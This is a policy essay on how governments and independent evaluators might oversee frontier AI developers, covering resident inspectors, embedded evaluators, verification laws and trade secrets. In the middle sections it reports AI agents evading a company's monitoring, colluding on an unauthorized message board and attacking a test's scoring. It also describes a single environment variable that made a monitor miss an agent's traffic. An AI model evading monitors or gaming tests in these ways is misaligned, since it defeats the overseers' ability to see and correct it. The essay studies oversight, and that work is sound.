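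Company engineers who inspect on a regulator's behalf know the product far better than any visiting official, and the regulator doesn't have to match their salaries. Better knowledge of the plant might have changed the outcome at Davis-Besse. The Boeing employees doing this work had the knowledge, but it didn't reach the FAA because their careers depended on the company. A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over which company employees act on its behalf and banned managers from interfering with them.

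The voluntary safety accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 relies even more on company staff. It calls for internal teams to monitor each laboratory's progress, according to the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. Unlike Boeing's engineers, these teams don't formally act for a regulator.

Another proposal would have the industry pay for inspectors without letting any single developer employ them. Thomas (2026) wants a federally supervised body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Google has adopted the idea in its policy proposals, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for something similar. Such a body would help with salaries and separate inspectors from the managers they inspect. But it would depend on fees from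 a few very large companies, so a regulator would have to watch it closely.

### The case for supervising AI developers

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision is justified only if no other kind of regulation can achieve its goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. He argues that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

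Under his proposal, the law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials would first receive regular reports from the developer and could then ask for more information, observe meetings and review documents. At first they might mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

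He argues first that AI develops so quickly that detailed rules soon become outdated, while supervisors can adjust what they look at as they learn. For example, an inspector who attends the engineers' meetings would hear about changes to an in-house model that a quarterly summary leaves out. But a legislature can write broad duties and leave the details to a code that is easier to update, as the EU has done. Rapid change also makes supervisors' knowledge outdated, and Silicon Valley Bank's examiners were slow to react to a problem that took about a year to develop. The pace of change is therefore a better argument against fixed thresholds than against the EU's approach, which already gives officials some of a supervisor's powers.

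Wills also argues that officials need discretion because the gravest risks are still speculative. Strict rules might restrict useful technology for no reason, while supervisors can watch a risk and step in only if it becomes real. Critics can answer that discretion lets officials be arbitrary and leaves companies unsure how to comply. This is a bigger problem in AI than in banking. A bank examiner can point to capital ratios and a long history of failed banks, but an AI inspector who objected to a training run would often have only a professional opinion, so politics could decide the matter. Given that CAISI's director reportedly lost his job over ties to Anthropic, a company out of favor could plausibly face harsher inspections. Wills acknowledges the danger of arbitrary decisions, but thinks careful design and hiring can control it. Requiring written reasons and allowing a quick appeal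 to a court would help.

The premise that governments can hire people with enough skill is probably the weakest. Wills suggests that officials will accept lower pay in return for public service and real authority, and AISI's success in recruiting supports this. But AISI offers interesting research on unreleased models, whereas a resident inspector would spend many days reading logs and sitting in on meetings. Bank supervision is already laborious, and an essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) also lists over-specialization and fear of making mistakes among its obstacles. Tarullo suggests that AI may be the best hope of improving bank supervision. Inspectors at an AI developer would need similar help to read its logs, preferably from a model made by someone else.

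Holding supervisors accountable remains difficult. Wills says that they often use their power effectively despite limited oversight, but confidentiality makes this hard for the public to verify. Banking partly addresses the problem by requiring an inspector general with access to the confidential files to investigate and publish a report when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum. A law on AI could require the same after any serious incident at a supervised developer. Such reports would still not cover needlessly strict supervision or near misses.

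### What carries over to AI

Resident inspection is expensive, so it suits industries with few companies and high stakes. Only a handful of developers build the most capable models, fewer than there are American nuclear sites. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Resident inspection fits that approach because an inspector assigned to a company can monitor models the company never releases.

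The cost would be small by the industry's standards. If a government put 20 inspectors in each of six developers and spent $500,000 a year on each inspector, including salary, equipment and support, it would spend $60 million a year, or $10 million per developer.

Finding 120 qualified people would be harder than finding the money. AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times a normal American civil service salary, and they barely have enough safety specialists themselves. The banking agencies partly solve this problem by setting their own pay scales and charging banks for supervision. An agency supervising AI companies could do the same, though it still couldn't match the top offers.

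Inspectors would also have no settled safety standard to apply. The NRC's resident inspectors compare what they see with detailed license conditions and decades of engineering experience. AI inspectors have no equivalent basis for deciding how much monitoring an in-house agent needs or what test result should stop a release. They could still establish and report facts, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised or whether staff had switched off a safeguard. This is a more modest role than deciding whether a model is safe, but it would be useful from the beginning, and the records might eventually help regulators write a standard.

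In the Medicare case, an inspector reading the same alerts as OpenAI's staff would probably have missed the break-in too. But an inspector with access to the security team's files could have learned of it about four weeks before the company told Services Australia. This would have helped the agency only if the law let inspectors warn agencies in other countries.

Inspectors could do most of this work remotely, as in British banking, because the important evidence consists of logs, test results and messages. Some time on site would still be worthwhile, because people say things in person that they don't put in writing, and inspectors can examine the weights on the company's own machines without creating another copy that could be stolen.

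### Whether any government has done it

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have stationed inspectors inside an AI developer to supervise its models. The closest known case is in China, where the Cyberspace Administration tested companies' models in 2024 by asking them questions. According to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, its auditors also reviewed the companies' training data and safety processes. An employee of one company in Hangzhou said a special team had come to its office and that passing the audit took several months. But the auditors came to approve a product, and nothing suggests they stayed after it passed.

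China has other officials inside technology companies. In 2015 its Ministry of Public Security announced plans for police offices at major internet firms, and since 2021 a state-backed investor has had a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary. Either arrangement could give the state information about AI, but there is no public evidence that these officials examine models. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that the Cyberspace Administration was being fairly hands-off, but this was hearsay from one late-night conversation.

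The EU AI Act's powers over general-purpose models extend to a developer's servers but don't expressly include entering its offices. The outside experts OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit are private evaluators. The arrangement is voluntary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

Developers disagree about how much power an outside examiner should have. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the American government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Both proposals focus on testing models, which is narrower than supervising a company.

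In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test developers' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This would give officials a testing power they now lack, but the auditors would not be resident inspectors. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would instead rely on independent verification organizations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

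According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it was still unclear what they would do about AI. President Trump had said in September that existing powers were adequate. A law creating government inspectors would need either his signature or a substantial number of Republican votes, because the Democrats' majorities of 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate fall short of the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto.

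## Independent evaluators working inside AI developers

In 2026, the outsiders with the most access to an AI developer came from small non-profit organizations. Like resident inspectors, they read internal records and tested systems that customers never use. People in the field call them embedded evaluators, meaning independent evaluators with employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

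A resident inspector's rights come from the law, but an embedded evaluator's come from a contract, which the developer can refuse to sign. Suppose both hear that a company switched off a safety monitor for a weekend. The inspector can demand the records and pass them to an agency that can fine the company. The evaluator can ask for the records, but the company may decline if the contract doesn't cover them. Even if the company hands them over, the contract determines how much the evaluator can publish about the incident.

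Contracts are quicker than statutes, though, and METR put the first embedded evaluator into Anthropic in March 2026.

### What the contract has to settle

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should answer before an assessment starts.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; whether models behave as their developer intends | All three, as a minimum |
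| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer likes, periodically, after an event, or unannounced | Continuous work, with extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
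| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Whom do they alert? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board; governments later |

The paper focuses on a developer's own use of AI because that is the hardest use for outsiders to study remotely. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testers, but it changes the originals constantly, and the testers would struggle to check that the copy still matched. These changes are also the reason to make assessments continuous.

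Charnock and colleagues want to reverse the usual presumption about access. Evaluators would get whatever they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information from a report, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the removed material affected the conclusions.

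The paper suggests reassuring nervous developers with exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. This seems unwise, because a developer with that right could host five assessments and allow only the two that went well to be published. Announcing every assessment at the start would limit the damage, since readers would notice if a report never appeared.

Governments come last in the recommended chain of alerts. Evaluators would alert an official body only to particularly serious problems that the company's own governance had failed to fix, and only once the practice has matured. That order makes sense if the aim is to persuade developers to let evaluators in, but it means a regulator would hear about a problem only after the company had failed to fix it.

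### The first engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's David Rein had to work inside Anthropic to find one of the flaws he identified during his three weeks there in March. By changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on), he could make Anthropic's software misclassify traffic from one of the company's own agents, which made the company much less likely to monitor that traffic. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The exercise was a pilot with one evaluator, who attacked only part of the monitoring system.

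The next engagement followed the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July, during which OpenAI's agents evaded the company's monitoring. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to study how the agents behaved. It first offered them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

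METR's report of 26 August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed more at learning how the test's scoring worked than at stealing the answers.

To read 70,000 items in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read about 3,900 a day, or eight a minute, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote afterward that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team also couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

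Longer preparation might have helped. On 28 July, two weeks after the attack, METR published its ideas about the access such investigations require. Evaluators already working at OpenAI would have known its systems and wouldn't have needed new terms for each visit.

METR's longest stay was at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. It used interviews and internal data, including scores for unreleased models, to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, also with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

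Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement that this project is separate from the embedded evaluators the company has promised (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The distinction matters for judging whether Anthropic has kept its promise, but much less for judging what outsiders can learn with this much access.

After promising embedded evaluators in September, Anthropic also joined with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Accenture could supply far more staff than METR, which would help with problems like the 70,000 messages. But Accenture also helps companies adopt Claude, under a partnership that it and Anthropic announced in December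 2025, so it has more to lose from a harsh report than the evaluation fee. Kalkar and colleagues already see tension over who may publish the findings.

### What OpenAI promised and what it signed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedded evaluators on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

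The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies signed on 29 September, calls for internal monitoring and an external auditor, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. A company could satisfy an auditor clause by giving the auditor much less than employee-like access, since auditors ordinarily see only what they need for a defined task.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. California sued the company that same week, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

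| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
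| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest example of such access. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that the team will look for attempts by models to subvert controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI will supply code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for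 models, periods and questions both sides have agreed on. It can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything simply because it is unfavorable.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that someone switched off the monitor for a weekend. If the engineer isn't on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing anything substantial. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo still can't publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

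This rule has a legitimate purpose, because engineers misremember things and a public report shouldn't rest on an overheard remark. But requiring Apollo to corroborate what it heard would serve that purpose without giving OpenAI a say. Under the actual rule, the engineer also knows that the company may trace an awkward disclosure back to them.

Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", is probably its best protection. If Apollo writes that OpenAI declined to confirm four statements about its monitoring, readers can draw their own conclusions from the refusal. Apollo can also disclose the effect of redactions. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but let Apollo explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. This works less well if OpenAI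 redacts so routinely that readers learn nothing from another redaction.

Critics say the agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees learn from those messages what their colleagues are worried about, so an evaluator who can't read them has to know already what to ask.

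OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

Critics are right that the pilot falls short of the promised "employee-like" access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says outright that its access is not comparable, even though Transluce has an interest in presenting its own project favorably. OpenAI has a fair point that its program goes beyond earlier testing. Transluce will read models' raw chains of thought and a large number of past training and test records. It also has six weeks, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet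 4.5 had one.

The choice of what to assess is a bigger weakness than the lack of Slack access. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior, including an analysis of internal incidents, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. California says there were 80 such incidents, so an outsider would have had plenty to study.

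### The dismissed researchers

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among the sharpest critics. All three were closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. They argue that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide things, and that the company has retreated from Altman's promise.

One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, outside evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why those talks were necessary after what Altman had promised, and says nobody had a good answer. This is a former employee's account of private conversations, but it fits the published terms, under which OpenAI decides on each request for more access.

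According to thezvi, the three were ostensibly dismissed for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, and outsiders can't tell without knowing what the researchers shared and what rules they had agreed to. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But an embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk, and they will have noticed that three colleagues who worked with evaluators lost their jobs. A clear written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator, with protection for anyone who follows it, would reassure them more than a list of approved names.

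### Whether access produces evidence

An evaluator can have a laptop and access to an AI developer's building and still learn very little. The engagements of 2026 give some idea of when access produces evidence.

Rein's finding about the environment variable is the clearest success. Anthropic's engineers could change the same setting, see the monitor misclassify the traffic and then check that their repair worked, so nobody had to trust Rein's judgment. Public readers still had to trust METR's account, but METR would have risked its reputation by inventing a flaw that Anthropic could disprove in minutes.

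At OpenAI the evaluators had many more records but less ability to use them. They already had more transcripts than they could read, so more transcripts would not have solved this. They needed more people, more time and a way to question the model. An unreliable AI reader can still help if people check a sample of its work. For example, if the investigators read a random 400 of the 70,000 items and found that the AI was wrong about 40, they could estimate its error rate over the whole set at roughly 7% to 13%. Checking that sample would take a day or two and would help readers judge how much to trust the AI's other conclusions, but it would be a poor way to find one crucial message.

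The evidence in METR's autumn study of Anthropic varied widely in quality. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they worked around 12 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. An outsider with access only to Slack might have published the estimate without these caveats.

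The test scores of unreleased models were more useful. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for a released model, Haiku 5.5. METR included newer, unreleased models and estimated 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so on this measure the private data did not contradict Anthropic's figure. Such a check has some value because the public previously had only the company's word for the number.

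Readers of the report can't check much of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argues that publishing what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was studying. This is a serious argument, though a company about to sell shares to the public would also have commercial reasons for making it, as he admits.

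Apollo Research argues that an independent evaluator can make a developer's claim more credible by examining material too sensitive to publish and reporting only whether the claim is true. The public already relies on financial auditors in much the same way. But the public must then trust the evaluator instead of the company, so the method's value depends entirely on the evaluator's independence.

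### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the best experiment on this question, which took place in the western Indian state of Gujarat. The state required its most polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

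The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants for two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, chosen at random, they changed several things at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- they paid the auditors a set fee from a central fund
- they sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements (a "back-check")
- in the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

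Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true share at 59%, so a favorable audit provided almost no evidence that a plant was clean. If auditors never accused a clean plant, then of every 100 plants they passed 93, of which 41 were clean. A favorable audit should therefore have raised a regulator's estimate of the chance that a plant was clean from 41% to only 44% (41 in 93).

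Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. As a rough illustration, if that reduction applied to the particulate figures, the number of dirty plants that pass would fall from 52 in every 100 plants audited to about 10. Auditors would then pass 51 plants, 41 of them clean, so a favorable report would be right about 80% of the time. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so their incentives explain more of the cheating than their character or skill.

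The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, this pattern suggests that accurate reports changed behavior where plants expected someone to act on them.

### How independent the AI evaluators are

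Most of the assessors at OpenAI are more financially independent of the company they assess than Gujarat's auditors are. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR also accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), according to METR's *Featured Research*. Apollo Research bars employees from evaluating any company in which they have a financial interest.

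Goodfire's independence is less clear. thezvi thinks its arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence. But its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers debug their training runs, which it could do well as a consultant without acting as a check on OpenAI.

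Evaluators who take no fee are still under pressure, because access is worth more than money to a research organization. An evaluator with no access to frontier systems has little to publish and will struggle to recruit. OpenAI has changed who pays, as Gujarat did, but it still controls who evaluates its systems. It chose all four assessors, must approve the individual staff whom Transluce sends, and can decide whom to invite next year. Unlike in Gujarat, nobody back-checks the results.

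There is some evidence that this hasn't made METR reluctant to criticize developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. Three months later, Anthropic let METR in for 11 weeks. But one developer's tolerance of criticism doesn't show that others would tolerate it, and nobody can count the evaluators who softened their criticism or were never invited.

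Copying the whole Gujarat system would be difficult. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable evaluators, and AI has only a handful, with different specialties. Assigning Goodfire to do Apollo's job would waste the expertise of both. The government or a common fund could start paying evaluators and commissioning back-checks long before random assignment becomes practical.

Back-checks might work better in AI than in Gujarat. Smoke blows away, so the technicians had to take a new sample on another day, whereas a second team at a developer can examine the same logs as the first. But Gujarat's auditors were measuring dust against a numerical limit, while two honest experts could disagree about whether a model's reasoning looks deceptive. Back-checks would therefore suit narrower questions, such as whether the company's monitor flagged a given set of transcripts.

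### Verification laws in California and elsewhere

Several legislatures want to license independent evaluators as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). California passed the first framework for classifying and regulating IVOs, SB 813, in September 2026. To be designated an IVO, an organization must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Organizations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028, and a companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

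However, SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, although it will let California certify who is fit to examine one. The designation may still help, because an insurer or a large customer could insist on a report from a designated body. But if IVOs depend on developers choosing to hire them, they will face much the same pressure as Gujarat's auditors did, even with state certification.

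Other proposals would create more demand:

- Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028.
- Connecticut has started a pilot in which the state selects up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards that it sets.
- Ohio lawmakers have proposed a voluntary license, while Virginia is studying whether IVOs would be useful at all.
- The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July, would make large developers undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO that the Commerce Department has licensed.

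The federal bill would address the biggest gap in California's law by making assessment compulsory. But that alone could worsen the problem of developers choosing their own assessors. If a developer must buy an assessment twice a year and can pick from a list, the most lenient organization on the list will get the most work. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and they still produced the 7% figure. Connecticut's plan comes closest to a remedy because the state chooses the assessor.

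Kalkar and colleagues also consider ways to separate who pays from who evaluates, including a common fund. They want IVOs to examine AI where people use it, such as in hiring, rather than only the most powerful models. They also worry that embedding will make evaluation on developers' terms seem normal before legislators have designed anything better. Although several of them belong to organizations that evaluate AI and could gain from a wider market, this worry is well founded. OpenAI has already written protocols for embedded assessment and says it hopes to help establish best practices for the industry, so a legislature that waits two years will probably start from those protocols.

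### What a regulator gains

Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public version will omit whatever OpenAI has redacted and any results on internal-only models. The published terms don't provide for giving a copy to any government, so regulators would get only the public version.

The restriction on internal-only models is especially unfortunate for regulators, because they know least about those models and Transluce will have access to at least one.

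Regulators with legal powers may be able to get the unredacted report anyway. Once OpenAI holds it, the European Commission could ask for it under Article 91 of the AI Act to check the company's compliance. In the United States, an agency or a court could demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

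They also warn that a developer that voluntarily hosts evaluators creates documents its opponents can use, while a rival that refuses them does not. If California obtained an assessor's report and used it against OpenAI, lawyers at other companies would advise giving evaluators less access. A legal duty to host evaluators would largely remove this disadvantage, since companies that would otherwise refuse them would face the same exposure. Without such a duty, a regulator may do better to ask only for prompt notice of serious unresolved dangers.

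A regulator also needs more than a report to order a remedy. In the EU, an embedded evaluator's finding could help the AI Office decide where to look and might save it months, but the Office would still need to conduct its own Article 92 evaluation before ordering a developer to reduce a systemic risk. California could use proof that a developer had broken its published framework, but none of the November assessments is designed to produce it.

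METR's study of Anthropic shows how many steps can separate an evaluator's finding from anyone with the power to act on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing her colleagues' project, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Violating this policy might not violate SB 53, because Anthropic published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with that law. Officials who wanted to check Cotra's assessment would also need the evidence that Anthropic removed. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

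## Trade secrets, security and constitutional limits

Anthropic removed METR's best evidence on the grounds that publishing it would show competitors how to speed up their research. That is a good reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but it doesn't explain why an official who must keep it secret shouldn't read it. Developers often fail to distinguish between these two audiences when they object to disclosure.

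### Secrecy toward the public and toward a regulator

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars finding out which data and training methods work best. A rival could learn the results from a single page, and publishing that page would be irreversible.

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, made this argument against California's AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since January 2026. The company said the law forced it to reveal "fiercely protected" secrets without compensation, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). But the law asks only for a "high-level summary". Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief supporting California, notes that developers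 don't have to produce datasets, algorithms or source code. A rival learns little from reading that a model trained on public web pages and licensed news. The objection would be stronger against a law that demanded the exact mixture.

A regulator can ask for the exact mixture and keep it confidential. Oregon does something similar with drug prices. Manufacturers report to a state agency, which must publish the reports but leave out trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020 they had claimed 4,865 secrets in 1,112 reports, and the industry says the total had passed 10,500 by the end of 2023. According to the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the agency had not published any of them, though the state's lawyer said it was "possible" that the pending lawsuit had influenced this. Officials could still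 read the full reports, including the claimed secrets withheld from the public.

### Theft, job changes and delay

A regulator that holds a copy of a model's weights gives thieves a second target. If the yearly chance of theft were 2% at the developer and 3% at the agency, and the two risks were independent, the chance of theft from at least one of them would be 4.9%. The agency may well be the easier target. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of the US commerce secretary, whose department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A thief could also remove the model's safeguards, so the theft could harm people other than the developer.

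The risk of theft is the developers' best argument against handing over weights. The argument is much weaker when officials examine the weights on the developer's own servers, because they don't need to make a copy. Attackers could still get in through an examiner's account, so the agency has to protect its staff's passwords and laptops as carefully as the developer protects its engineers'.

Developers also worry about what inspectors remember. Someone who has inspected four companies knows what each one tried and what failed, and a rival might hire that person for that knowledge. California, where several leading developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. But the developers' own engineers already move between these companies and take far more detailed knowledge with them. Agencies can reduce the additional risk by limiting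 how many companies each inspector sees and by extending the waiting period used in banking to cover jobs at an inspected company's rivals, although a long wait would make inspectors harder to recruit.

The last common objection is cost and delay. If a new model would earn $100 million a month, holding it back for a four-week examination costs roughly that much, and foreign rivals may not have to wait. Examiners can shorten the delay by starting while the developer is still running its own tests, or avoid it by starting after release, though by then customers are already using the model. Either way, engineers have to spend time answering questions. A regulator can limit this by asking narrow questions, but it needs skilled staff to choose them.

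### The EU's confidentiality rules

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only data strictly necessary for their task, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion limits what a thief could take, but it could destroy evidence that a court wants 20 years later. The Commission may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality agreement. If it learned a developer's secrets while investigating an incident like the Medicare breach, it would need such an agreement before sharing them with Australian regulators.

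Under Article 3(2) of the procedural rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, outside experts who test a model must commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess their security before appointing them and can dismiss them if their security lapses. Their duty of professional secrecy continues after the work ends, but Article 3 does not bar them from taking a job with a rival of the model's developer.

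When the Commission accuses a company of breaking the Act, the company has a right to see the evidence, which may include another company's secrets. Article 8 limits who can see those secrets. Suppose the case against OpenAI relied partly on documents from Anthropic. OpenAI would get redacted copies of the documents cited in the preliminary findings. Only a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could read the unredacted file, and they couldn't pass its contents to OpenAI. If one of them joined OpenAI or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years afterward, both that person and OpenAI would have to tell the Commission. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document from these outsiders too.

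Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to mark each confidential passage, justify each confidentiality claim, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can also reject a claim or decide that an overriding interest favors disclosure. It must then give the company a week to object and, if the company objects, wait at least another week before disclosing the material.

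This procedure should discourage blanket claims like those Oregon received, provided the Commission has enough staff to challenge them. But nobody has tested the procedure on an AI developer, because Article 9 protects documents that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, and the Commission had opened none by early December.

### How secrecy claims defeat requests in court

People who sue a developer have no equivalent of Article 91 and must persuade a judge to order disclosure. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases*, by Cen and colleagues, examines how companies resist. Companies argue either that the other side doesn't need the material or that producing it would cost too much. The study discusses selected cases, so it can't show how often these arguments succeed.

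In *Chubbs*, a California appeals court refused in 2015 to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA program. A defense expert had shown that she understood the program's method, which the court took as a sign that she didn't need the code. But a description of the method doesn't reveal mistakes in the code. The court also relied on published validation studies. In the later New Jersey case, judges noticed that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies in question.

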